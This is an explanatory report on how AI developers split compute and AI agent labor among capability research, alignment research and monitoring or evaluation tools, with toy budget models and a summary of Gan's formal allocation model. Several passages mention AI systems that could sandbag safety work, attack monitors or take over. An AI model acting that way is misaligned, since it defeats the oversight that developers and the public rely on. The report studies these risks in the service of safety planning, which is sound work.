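# How AI developers should divide compute and AI labor among capability research, alignment research and tools for restraint

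## What competes for a developer's compute and AI labor

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build and run their systems on large numbers of specialised chips. A chip can help train a stronger model, answer customers' questions or test whether a model behaves as its makers want, but only one of these at a time. Developers also have a growing number of AI agents, programs that use the developers' own models to write code, run experiments and do other research tasks with limited supervision. A developer has to decide how much of both to devote to making models more capable, to making them safe, and to the monitoring and testing that would let it slow down or stop. Outsiders have seen little of how developers decide this. Anthropic published some figures in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Two months later,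 in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) proposed that every developer publish such figures and that outside auditors check them.

*Compute* is the processing capacity of AI chips, measured in chip-hours or as a share of a developer's total. Because fleets mix several kinds of chip, analysts often convert them into "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a running estimate in this unit. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's fleet at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, some 17 times its size two years before. Anthropic's spending has grown at a similar rate. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in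 all of 2023.

Compute is scarce even though the supply is growing this fast, because a developer's fleet is fixed on any given day and every group inside the company could use more of it. Developers can also bid chips away from other buyers, since Epoch AI estimates that the five best-supplied developers probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That would enlarge next year's fleet, but the company still has to decide which groups get the chips it has this week.

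*AI labor* is the research, engineering and review work that agents do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Reuters reported that by August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*).

*Opportunity cost* is the value of the best alternative use that a unit of compute or labor gives up. Suppose a developer uses a thousand chips for a week to test whether a new model deceives its users. The opportunity cost is whatever the chips would have yielded in their best other use, perhaps a week of customer revenue or an experiment that would have improved the next model. Unlike the rent for the chips, it doesn't appear on an invoice. It can be close to nothing if the chips would have sat unused. It also depends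 on who is judging the value. A company may highly value a month's lead over a competitor, while the public might value it little or even count it as a harm.

### Four uses of one pool

Serving customers takes a large part of the compute. Running a finished model is called *inference*, and external inference serves paying customers and other outside users. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for external inference and half for research and development, according to Epoch AI's reading of reported figures. In 2024, research and development took a larger share, at about $5 billion against about $2 billion for inference, though Epoch AI warns that these numbers come from documents for investors and include projections for the last quarter. Developers rent chips with the revenue from external inference, so they can't simply move that compute to safety work.

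Capability research is work that makes models more capable. The large training runs that produce released models use only a minority of its compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs took roughly 10 percent of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12 percent at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, also in China. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic training data and models that were never released. These figures cover only three companies and have wide error bars. Still, if most research compute goes to many smaller jobs, a developer can shift some of it to safety work by dropping a few experiments, without canceling its final training run.

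Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Much like capability research, it uses chips to train experimental models and run them many times to see what they do, which is part of why the two are hard to tell apart in a developer's accounts. Dean and Larsen count any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capability work, even if it also helps safety, and count research as alignment work only if such side effects are minimal. An alignment method that also makes a model more useful to customers would therefore count as capability work. They concede that they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases.

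The last use is *restraint tools*, this report's term for the monitoring, evaluation and verification that show when a developer needs to hold back and whether it is doing so. These are the hardest to find in the accounts. Dean and Larsen list the classifiers that detect misuse in customers' requests separately, but they count tests of a model before release as internal inference, along with the company's coding agents. To find the total cost of restraint tools, a reader would have to add up figures from several places.

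Some compute also sits idle. Developers keep spare machines on standby, wait for new racks to come into service and lose time to failed jobs. Denain and Wu point out that research leaves more compute idle than final training runs do, because researchers stop to debug and to decide what to try next. Safety work may be able to use some of this idle time without taking compute from other work, but a spare machine that has to be ready when another fails is already serving a purpose.

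### Carlsmith's three security factors

These uses describe where the chips go. They don't say what a developer needs from them in order to stay safe. For that the most useful vocabulary comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the third essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*

He starts from a deliberately simple picture. Put the power of AI systems on a single scale. A developer's *capability frontier* is the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far, and its *safety range* extends up to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Three "security factors" bear on whether a developer manages this:

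- **Safety progress** widens the safety range, or makes it cheaper to build a given level of capability safely. Work on a model's motivations belongs here, and so do limits on what a misbehaving system could do.
- **Risk evaluation** tracks where the frontier and the edge of the range lie, and forecasts where the next step will put them. Tests for dangerous capabilities belong here, along with forecasts and structured arguments that a system is safe.
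- **Capability restraint** steers or halts development so that the frontier stays inside the range. The caution of a single company counts, as do agreements between companies and enforcement by governments.

Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime give off poison gas when anyone touches them. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and capability restraint is the explorers' ability to stand still until the way is clear.

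Evaluation falls under risk evaluation by definition, and so does most monitoring when its job is to gather evidence about what systems are doing. But monitors can also intervene. Anthropic screens every action its internal agents take before they carry it out, and blocks some of them (Soni). This limits what a rogue agent could do, which is safety progress in Carlsmith's sense, and the log of blocked actions is evidence for risk evaluation. Carlsmith lists credible ways of checking that others keep their commitments under capability restraint, so verification belongs there. "Restraint tools" therefore span his categories, though they fall mostly under risk evaluation. I suspect this wouldn't trouble him, since he writes in a footnote that risk evaluation overlaps notably with safety progress, because making a system safe and knowing whether it is safe are closely tied (Carlsmith).

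He acknowledges that the picture leaves out a good deal. Capability has many dimensions, and safety is a matter of probability rather than a sharp threshold. People who think AI development is safe by default may think the range has no limit. The vocabulary is still useful for thinking about budgets, but developers can't use it to calculate what percentage to spend on each area.

### Restraint is not the same thing as its tools

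Restraint tools use compute and labor. Someone has to run the tests, operate the monitors and read the results, and the chips running them can't do other work at the same time. The developer must commit these resources whether or not it ever slows down.

Restraint itself frees compute, because a developer that postpones a training run has chips left over. Dean and Larsen build their proposal on this fact and illustrate it with an invented company. A slowdown reduces the share of the company's compute that goes to capability research from 66 percent to 20 percent, and 51 percent then goes to customers. The numbers are made up, but a slowdown would clearly free compute from capability research for other uses.

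Slowing capability research delays the next model and whatever good it would have done. It also reduces revenue, though perhaps not immediately. Chips that move from research to serving customers can earn more this quarter, but the company loses revenue later, when it has no better model to sell. Rivals may also gain ground. Carlsmith observes that one careful developer does not make the others careful, and that the fear of a competitor's advantage pushes each of them towards greater risks. Unlike the price of an evaluation, the ground a developer loses depends on what other companies do. A developer that slows down alone could lose a lot, but nobody loses much if everyone slows down together.

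So more compute and AI labor can't produce restraint in the way that they produce tests. Among the milestones that might help, Carlsmith includes AI labor that makes a global pause more feasible by assisting with monitoring, negotiation and enforcement. But he adds that if governments could already arrange a pause and lack only the will, it isn't clear how much AI labor would help. The same applies within a single company, where excellent monitors are of little use if an executive has decided to ignore them.

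### Why chips and agents are separate constraints

Agents run on chips, so every hour of AI labor comes out of the developer's pool of compute. But compute and AI labor aren't interchangeable, because an agent's output often has to wait for something else. An agent might propose a hundred changes to a training method in an hour, but finding out which of them work takes experiments, which need more chips and time to run. A person may then have to check the result.

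At Anthropic, human review of code has already become the new bottleneck, according to The Decoder, which connects this with Amdahl's law. The law comes from computer engineering. If a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Say that writing code is half of a project and agents do it ten times as fast. The project then speeds up by a factor of about 1.8. With infinitely fast agents the factor would still be only 2, because the other half of the work takes as long as ever.

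A November 2026 report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, may show something like this. It covers METR's 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. Staff who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). The gap could arise because reviews and experiments held the work back, or because people overrated their own productivity in quick Slack polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

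METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI, though that number is very uncertain (Infobae). So AI labor can change a company's pace without a matching change in compute, and a developer that counts only chips in its budget will miss this.

How long the bottlenecks will last is uncertain. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but it said it had no confidence in that conclusion, and Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful (Infobae). In Anthropic's most extreme scenario, where AI systems improve themselves without human help, only compute would limit the pace (The Decoder). For now, a developer that wants more alignment research may need reviewers more than chips, because more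 agents would only add to the work awaiting review.

This is a reason to measure the inputs separately. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose metrics for doing so. One is the capital share of research spending, the part that goes to things like chips instead of wages. They also want to know whether people's ability to oversee automated research can keep up with its speed, which can't be determined by counting chip-hours.

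### A share of what?

The *safety share* is the fraction of some total amount of compute that goes to safety work, so it is meaningful only when that total is specified. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, though it calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative. If, hypothetically, $205 million of the research compute went to safety, the safety share would be 5 percent of research compute, or 3 percent of the $6.8 billion spent on all compute.

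The two shares also change differently over time. If spending on inference doubled the next year and nothing else changed, the safety share of research compute would stay at 5 percent while the safety share of all compute fell to about 2 percent, even though the safety team had lost no compute. Research compute is the better total for judging a developer's research priorities, while all compute is better for estimating how much safety work the company could do if it chose to, since chips that serve customers could in principle do that work too.

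Reporters can easily mistake which total a share refers to. When Anthropic published its safety shares in September 2026, Soni reported them for Reuters as shares of the compute used for AI research. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary described the same figures as shares of the company's "computing resources" and the work as safety monitoring. If a company splits its compute evenly between research and customers, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, that mistake would double its apparent safety budget.

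A figure for a developer's total compute also needs a date. A fifth of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2023 equals little more than 1 percent of what it had two years later, so the size of a promise like OpenAI's, of 20 percent of its compute, depends on which year's compute it covers.

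## Whether alignment work and restraint raise each other's value

A developer that slows down gains time, and alignment research takes time even when AI systems do most of it. Carlsmith bases his case for restraint on this in a March 2026 essay. But if nobody learns anything about alignment during a pause, the next system will be as dangerous as it would have been without the pause. So the value of an extra month depends on how much alignment work researchers do in it. Likewise, a faster way of doing alignment research is worth more to a developer that has a year to use it than to one that has six weeks.

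Two activities are *complements* when doing more of one makes each additional unit of the other more valuable. If alignment research and restraint are complements, a developer should be wary of putting its whole safety budget into either. How wary it should be depends on numbers that nobody has measured, but a simple model can show which ones matter.

Carlsmith's discussion of how long to wait shows this dependence most plainly. Even a perfectly coordinated pause has drawbacks, because people go on dying of things that safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) might cure, and civilization stays exposed to pandemics and nuclear war. He puts the death rate at about 0.75 percent a year and the non-AI risk to civilization at roughly 0.1 percent a year. On those figures, another year of delay is worth it if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.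 He thinks this is easy to achieve for a few years, though maybe not for decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose model Carlsmith discusses, counts only people alive today and so favors shorter delays. In that model, the case for waiting depends on how fast the risk falls, so even a 99 percent risk wouldn't justify a long wait if waiting did nothing to reduce it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches a similar result formally, finding that delay only prolongs the exposure to danger if safety researchers learn nothing.

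Alignment research and restraint both need reliable risk evaluation. Alignment researchers have to know whether a method worked, and a developer that holds back has to know when to stop and when it can continue. Carlsmith prefers standards that apply again at each new level of capability, with a real prospect of meeting them, to one long pause after which the race resumes unchanged. A developer with poor tests could build something dangerous or give up a year of benefits for nothing.

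### Dividing a fixed budget

A developer dividing a fixed budget should compare the value of the last unit it gives to each use. If one more unit of restraint tools would be worth more than the last unit of alignment research, it should move that unit to restraint tools. It should keep moving units until the last one is worth the same in every use, or until one use has none left to move. Average returns can be misleading, because the next chip could do more good in monitoring even if the alignment team has achieved far more per chip so far.

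Take a developer with 20 units of compute and AI labor to divide between alignment research (*a*) and restraint tools (*r*). It has 6 months before it would otherwise build a system that it can't make safe. Each unit of restraint tools adds a month, perhaps because better tests persuade the board to wait. Alignment progress runs at 1 per month with no funding from this budget, since outsiders publish their work, and each unit of funding adds 0.2. All of these numbers are invented. Then

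progress = months available × progress per month = (6 + *r*)(1 + 0.2*a*), with *a* + *r* = 20.

If the developer puts all 20 units into alignment, it gets 6 months at 5 per month, or 30. If it puts them all into restraint tools, it gets 26 months at 1 per month, or 26. The best split is 10.5 units for alignment and 9.5 for restraint tools, which gives 15.5 months at 3.1 per month, or about 48. That is 60 percent more than it gets from putting everything into alignment.

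The marginal values explain why. One more unit of restraint tools adds a month, which is worth the progress researchers make in it, 1 + 0.2*a*. One more unit of alignment research adds 0.2 to the progress made in every available month, so it is worth 0.2(6 + *r*). When all 20 units are in alignment research, one more unit of restraint tools is worth 5 and one more unit of alignment research only 1.2, so the developer should move units to restraint tools. At the best split, one more unit of either is worth 3.1.

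Now suppose the tools are weaker and a unit adds only 0.2 months. With everything in alignment, a unit of restraint tools is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1, which is less than 1.2, so the developer should put nothing into them. The two activities are still complements, because more alignment work raises the value of any extra time. Here the increase is too small to justify the tools. The break-even point is 0.24 months per unit, or about a week, and it falls as the budget grows. With more than 25 units, even these weak tools should get some of the budget, because the developer can do more alignment work in each extra day. A company that is right to neglect restraint tools while it is small may therefore need to start building them as it grows.

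One month per unit is a generous assumption, since the tools buy no time at all if executives ignore them.

### What moves the best split

Small changes in the assumptions lead to very different budgets. Each row of the table below changes one assumption in the original example. The splits matter here, not the totals, because the totals rest on different assumptions.

| Change to the example | Restraint tools | Alignment | Progress |
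|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 10.5 | 48 |
| A unit of restraint tools adds only 0.2 months | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| The developer starts with 24 months instead of 6 | 0.5 | 19.5 | 120 |
| Alignment funding has diminishing returns | 13.3 | 6.7 | 64 |
| Progress can't exceed 2 per month | 15 | 5 | 42 |
| Rivals limit the time to 10 months | 4 | 16 | 42 |

A developer that already has two years should spend nearly everything on alignment research in that time. Diminishing returns favor spending more on gaining time. In that row, monthly progress grows with the square root of alignment funding and reaches the same 5 at 20 units, so the first few units achieve most of the gain and the rest do more good when spent on gaining time.

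The limit on monthly progress represents work that researchers can't do in parallel. In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares gives a toy case in which aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years. Teams can split 900 of those years into five-year pieces and work on them in parallel. The other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces that extra people can't speed up. If advanced AI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it completes all 900 divisible years, because only 24 years remain for the 25-year pieces. Soares directs this argument at researchers who accept some capability spillover because their work helps alignment more. He places theoretical work, such as finding the right concepts for thinking about minds, among the tasks that need serial time. Observing how existing models behave is easier to divide among researchers.

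Some of his readers weren't persuaded. One argued that engineering work is much easier to divide up than mathematics, citing the pace of technology in wartime. The reply was that alignment is still far from being a well-specified engineering problem. Another reader thought developers might manage without a complete theory. Practical methods that work on today's systems could help them align the next ones, and so on, provided the methods stay ahead of the systems. That would make serial time less of an obstacle, but this reader expected it to require coordination not to build anything more powerful than people know how to align, so it still relies on restraint.

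Large numbers of AI agents wouldn't remove the limit. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that more researchers speed progress only as far as someone can divide the work, prevent duplication and combine the results. More chips let a developer run more experiments at once, but each takes as long as before because some steps have to wait for earlier ones. Trammell expects agents to be much easier to coordinate than people, which might bring a large one-time gain, and he says that researchers have barely studied where the ceiling lies. The same ceiling applies to capability research. If capability research reaches it first, developers get extra time without deliberately slowing down, and restraint tools lose some of their value. If alignment research reaches it first, more agents won't help much and time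 becomes the scarce input.

### Restraint that rivals don't match

Rivals can limit how much time a developer gains from restraint. In the last row of the table, a competitor will build the dangerous system after 10 months whatever the developer does, so only the first 4 units of restraint tools add any time. A developer that is ahead can slow down, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", but only for as long as its lead allows. A developer can also drop out of the race and give its research away. This frees resources for alignment, but the developers still in the race continue to pose the danger.

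A developer that slows down alone may also become less careful later. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people choosing between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development when they fell behind. A game is weak evidence of how companies behave, but a developer planning to pause alone should at least consider what it will do once it is behind.

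Even a broad agreement between governments would gain only limited time. Carlsmith uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause might slow these efficiency gains, and automated research might speed them up. Carlsmith concludes that limits on compute could plausibly hold for a few years, but he doubts they could hold for decades. He thinks those few years would be the most valuable for alignment research anyway.

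Carlsmith also thinks people are too quick to assume that rivals will never match restraint. Suppose extinction has a 50 percent chance if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if the other country does, and 10 percent if both hold back. If the other side rushes, you have a strong reason to rush too. If it holds back, rushing would add 40 percentage points of risk, so holding back can easily be the better choice. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which both sides do well if each expects the other to cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would defect regardless. If the race is a stag hunt, tools that let each side check on the other could be worth much more than the extra months they give their owner. But Carlsmith concedes that this reasoning fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger, because that side will rush whatever it expects the other to do.

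### When alignment progress replaces restraint

In the worked example more progress is always better, so alignment work can only make time more valuable. A developer may instead need a certain amount of progress and have little use for more. Say its next system is safe once total progress reaches 40. With all 20 units in alignment, its progress is 5 a month and it needs 8 months, 2 more than it has. A breakthrough that raises monthly progress to 7.5 would let it reach 40 in a little over 5 months, and it wouldn't need restraint. So alignment work can raise the value of restraint while a developer is far from safe, and then lower it as safety becomes achievable in the time available. In Gan's model, too, the value of a month first rises and then falls as safety research gets more productive.

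This is fine if the progress is real. But a developer could also fix only the failures its tests catch. Its systems would then look safer, and the company and the government would see fewer of the alarming incidents that might have persuaded them to slow down. Carlsmith raises related worries that relying on AI systems for safety work could give an excuse to people who want to push ahead, make everyone complacent, and draw attention and money away from restraint. A developer that cut its evaluation budget because alignment seemed to be going well would lose its main way of finding out whether that was true.

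Alignment research can also make restraint harder in practice. A ban that allows alignment research on capable models is harder to specify than a ban on all advanced development. Its administrators have to provide chips for the research, decide who gets access to the models, and stop useful methods from leaking to illicit projects. Carlsmith accepts these complications because he thinks the main point of restraint is to let such research go ahead.

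Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would drop alignment research for now, arguing that people aren't currently smart enough to solve alignment and should use a pause to enhance human intelligence first. Carlsmith answers that biological enhancement would probably take more than a decade, longer than he expects a pause to last, and that technical alignment work could make a difference with or without much restraint. He allows that someone confident that only a ban of several decades could save humanity would have reason to work on the ban alone. The disagreement is mostly about how hard alignment is and how long a ban could hold. Restraint would have some value even without any alignment research, because governments could use the time to prepare for advanced AI in other ways.

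### What AI labor adds to each side

AI labor could greatly raise the productivity of alignment research, which has so far been treated as a fixed number. Carlsmith argues that developers should use AI labor to strengthen all three of his security factors. For safety progress, AI agents could propose and run alignment experiments or harden other people's computers against rogue systems. For risk evaluation, they could design tests, examine safety cases and make forecasts, which have the advantage that they can eventually be checked against what happens. For restraint, they could design on-chip monitoring or inspect a rival's facilities without exposing its secrets.

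His reasoning starts from two feedback loops. In one, better AI systems speed up capability research, which produces still better systems. In the other, developers use safe systems to improve the security factors, which gives them safe access to stronger systems. If only the capability loop benefits from AI labor, he expects capabilities to outrun safety quickly unless there is a lot of restraint. He argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that people are too slow and too few to keep up. His milestone there is an "alignment MVP", a safe AI system that does alignment research at least as well as the top human experts.

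He thinks AI labor may help less with restraint, which his essay on the subject calls "an especially political problem." If so, another thousand agents would probably do more for alignment research than for restraint, at least once the basic monitoring is in place. Executives' and diplomats' time may be worth more on restraint. A developer should therefore apply the marginal rule to each kind of labor separately.

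Carlsmith takes seriously three objections to using AI labor for alignment research, and considers them fundamental. People may be unable to tell whether an AI system's alignment research is any good. A system that wants power may deliberately do worse on safety work than on other work. And a system capable enough to help may already be capable enough to take over. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, go further, arguing that enhanced humans would have to make the main advances first. Carlsmith replies that giving up on AI labor now would discard the most powerful tool available before anyone has seriously tried to use it. That is a good reason to try, but it doesn't show that the attempt will work.

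A critic commenting on the same essay objected that the framework treats the level of capability a developer reaches and the level it can handle safely as separate quantities, when they are "very much not independent". Carlsmith agreed that they aren't independent but found it natural to ask whether safety keeps up with capability. The dependence is a bigger problem for dividing a budget, because the worked example assumes that a unit of alignment research never brings the dangerous system closer. If the research also advances capabilities, it does bring that system closer, and the unit is worth less than 0.2(6 + *r*).

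### When safety costs the most

The best split also changes as systems grow stronger. The common term *safety tax*, as Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager use it in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, means the resources a developer devotes to safety at the expense of performance. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, notes that people talk about safety in two ways that seem to conflict. Some talk treats alignment as a problem that can be solved, after which the tax could end, and some treats safety as taking a constant fraction of resources forever. He reconciles the two by letting the tax vary with the level of capability. The problem has a solution if the tax falls to zero beyond some level, but if the tax stays flat, developers have to keep devoting resources to safety.

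For AI, Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems about as smart as people would have trouble building a power base, which limits the danger they pose. Much later, researchers should know a good deal about building safe minds. In between, systems are dangerous and the theory of how to make them safe is incomplete. Capability research may also have pulled ahead of alignment research by then, because developers can score a model's abilities more easily than its safety, and work that is easy to score is easier to automate. The later decline in the tax is the least certain part of this forecast. It assumes that AI systems will become good at judging questions nobody can test directly, which developers can't count on.

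If the demands of safety peak at some point, a constant safety share will be too high at some times and too low at others. Developers would want to prepare before the peak by building up their ability to meet those demands, including their ability to hold back together. Carlsmith suggests holding back during a "sweet spot", when AI systems are strong enough to improve safety radically but can't yet disempower humanity. Pausing earlier gives developers time that AI labor can't yet use well, while pausing later means working with systems that could already take over. There may be no such period, or it may pass too quickly to matter. He also doubts that developers can simply save restraint for the right moment. Companies and governments that practice it early may find it easier later, and a developer that races ahead while promising to stop at the last moment gives others reason to doubt it.

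### Whether developers would follow the rule

The marginal rule assumes that a developer wants safety and allocates its resources accordingly. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* examines when this assumption holds. In the model, a developer gives up some usefulness to get some safety, and its safety budget is how much usefulness it will give up. Better safety technology gets it more safety for the same sacrifice. Measures like monitors use little of the budget, while refraining from training or deploying an AI model whose risks the developer can't reduce uses much more. The paper's model therefore treats alignment research and restraint as ways of getting safety that sacrifice different amounts of usefulness.

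The model works well for what Redwood Research calls a "rushed reasonable developer", one that shares your concerns but has, for example, a dangerous competitor a year behind it. Such a developer puts its resources into whatever reduces risk most for the resources used. If further progress brings diminishing returns, a developer that gets better at capability research will choose to devote more of them to safety, which may surprise people who favor restraint. Redwood Research adds that the effect is weaker than it sounds because advances spread to rivals, and Soares would object that the progress also uses up serial time.

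The model can also work when the developer cares less about safety than you do, as long as someone who understands the risks does the bargaining. If valued employees threaten to quit, the company may agree to changes up to a certain cost and let them choose which ones. The model fails when the pressure comes from people with other ideas about safety. A company that wants to satisfy regulators, the public or poorly informed staff will do whatever satisfies them at the lowest cost, and that may do little for safety. A larger safety share then isn't very reassuring, because the company could spend it on measures that only appear to help.

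Redwood Research therefore suggests that advocates sometimes ask for specific measures and judge them partly by political feasibility. It also favors techniques that outsiders can check even if the company isn't sincere, such as AI control, which aims to keep a system from doing harm even if it is misaligned. One reader replied that monitors can be attacked, and that agents with better hacking skills could undo many of the gains.

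Michael Dickens (2025), in *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?*, doubts that companies would switch their AI labor to alignment. Many safety plans rely on what he calls "alignment bootstrapping", in which a company builds AI that can do research but isn't yet an existential threat, then uses it to speed up alignment work. Dickens points out that companies already employ many human researchers but assign only a small percentage of them to alignment, and he asks why they would treat human-level AI differently. He argues that the leading company will have a competitor a few months behind it, as it does now, and will have the same excuse for putting capabilities first.

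He is skeptical of the obvious answer, that today's systems aren't dangerous and companies will change their priorities once the danger is close, because the companies are already behaving recklessly. He thinks they should prove they will change by putting safety first now. His argument rests on past behavior, which can't rule out a change but does put the burden of proof on the companies. The disclosures that Dean and Larsen propose would let outsiders see whether companies had begun to change.

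Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that the plan might not need a change of priorities. If a company keeps 5 percent of its resources on alignment, that 5 percent will accomplish more as its AI systems improve, which could be enough to keep pace. He cautioned that this depends on how hard alignment is compared with capability research, and that a larger share would always help.

If AI labor makes both capability and alignment research ten times as fast, researchers make ten times as much alignment progress each month but have only a tenth as many months before a dangerous system arrives, so total alignment progress stays the same. To increase it, a developer needs alignment research to speed up more than capability research does, a larger share for alignment, or more time. Greenblatt thinks alignment research could speed up more because compute shortages may hold capability research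 back more. He also thinks that pausing capability work for even a few years, once AI systems are roughly as able as people, would massively improve the situation, though he considers such a pause unlikely.

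## Formal models of how to split compute

The worked example above divided a safety budget and left out customers. A developer that wants more safety research could take the compute from capability research, from customers or from both. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out which choice sacrifices less and when the developer should use the extra compute. His model covers a single developer under a regulator's control. Economists who model races between developers, or a whole society's spending on AI safety, start from other assumptions and sometimes give the opposite advice.

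### Capability, knowledge and hazard

Gan splits a developer's compute into three shares: *x* for capability research, *s* for safety research and *i* for customers. The shares sum to one:

*x* + *s* + *i* = 1.

He uses "safety research" to mean work that reduces the chance that people permanently lose control of AI, so it is close to alignment research.

Capability, *F*, runs from 0, when AI has fully automated coding, to 1, when AI outperforms top human experts. The time between the two is the *takeoff period*. During it, capability advances at the pace

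φ(*F*)(*xK*)^ε.

*K* is the developer's total compute, and *xK* is the amount that goes to capability research. The factor φ(*F*) rises with *F* because a more capable model does research faster. AI labor enters the model only through this factor. The exponent ε measures how strongly the pace of research responds to compute. Gan sets it at 1/2, which makes the pace proportional to the square root of research compute. If a developer cuts its research share from 50 to 40 percent, a reduction of one fifth, the pace falls to √(40/50), or about 0.89, of its old value, a slowdown of only about 11 percent.

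The delay is also modest, because the developer's compute keeps growing during the takeoff. If the developer halves its research share, a takeoff that would have lasted 18 months lasts 4.1 months longer. By the same formula, the cut from 50 to 40 percent adds about 1.3 months. Without growth in compute, halving the share would add 7.5 months.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which lowers all later danger. The hazard is the probability per month that a catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened yet:

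hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × pace] × e^(−*S*).

*h*(*F*) is *state risk*, the danger of having a model of capability *F* in use for another month. Each month gives people more chances to misuse the model, and gives the model more chances to act against its developer's intentions. *k*(*F*) is *step risk*, the danger of training a stronger model. It depends on how far capability advances, not on how long that takes. A developer that slows down faces the same step risks but more state risk, since it spends longer at each level. In return, it knows more when it reaches each level. Each increase of about 0.69 in *S* halves the hazard from then on.

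Unlike in the earlier worked example, an extra month can do harm here. Slowing capability research adds more danger than it removes if safety researchers learn at less than about 16 percent of the rate in Gan's main scenario.

The regulator chooses the shares that make a catastrophe least likely, within two limits. The *service budget* caps the value that customers lose compared with full speed. Gan mostly sets it at 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about 2.1 months' worth. Value grows with the square root of the compute that customers get, so each additional chip the regulator takes from them causes a larger loss of value. The budget counts losses both from having fewer chips now and from having to wait longer for better models, so Gan can compare the two sources of compute. The *deadline* prevents any level of capability from arriving more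 than 12 months late. It represents a rival that would otherwise overtake the developer.

### The scenario behind the numbers

The main figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has also proposed minimum shares of compute for safety research and for customers. In that example, takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75 percent chance of ending in a loss of control, which falls to 40 percent under a strict safety regime. Gan treats this regime as a 12-month pause at the start. For the pause to help that much, safety research would have to be very productive, with about eight months of it at its normal level halving the hazard.

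Gan assumes most of the model's other values. At full speed, the developer puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. Its compute doubles every six months. By the end of the takeoff period, its best model does research ten times as fast and serves customers ten times as well as its best model did at the start. Half of the hazard is state risk, and three quarters of it comes in the second half of the rise in capability.

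Safety research has steeply diminishing returns. Half of the normal learning happens without dedicated compute, for example when the developer studies models it has already deployed. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute, so doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

### Whether customers or capability research should pay

Suppose that all the extra compute for safety research comes from the customers' share, and that the shares stay constant over time. Under the service budget, the safety share can then rise from 5 to 14.8 percent, while the customers' share falls from 45 to 35.2 percent. Customers lose more than a fifth of their compute but only 11.5 percent of its value. Capability arrives on the same dates as before, and safety researchers learn roughly 36 percent faster. The probability of catastrophe falls from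 75 to about 58 percent.

The regulator considers adding one more percentage point of safety research. It can take the point from customers again or start slowing capability research. The table uses Gan's figures and measures services in the units of his index. At full speed, customers would receive about 31 of these units over the whole takeoff period.

| Source of one more point of safety compute | Hazard removed | Services lost | Hazard removed per unit of services |
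|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all the chips it frees | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use none of them | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Taking a point from capability research removes about 25 percent more hazard, because slower progress gives safety researchers more time before each new level. It also delays the end of the takeoff period by about three days. In the model, capability research stops when that period ends, which frees half the developer's chips. If customers can use all those chips at once, their share jumps from 35 to 95 percent that day, so they lose a lot of compute for each day of delay. If the chips suit training and can't serve customers, the delay only makes customers wait longer for better models.

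Gan puts the break-even point at 63.5 percent of the developer's compute. If customers can use more than that share after the takeoff period, moving compute from them to safety now sacrifices less than moving it from capability research. If they can use less, capability research should give up compute too. The threshold applies to customers' share after the takeoff period and is not a target for the share that goes to safety.

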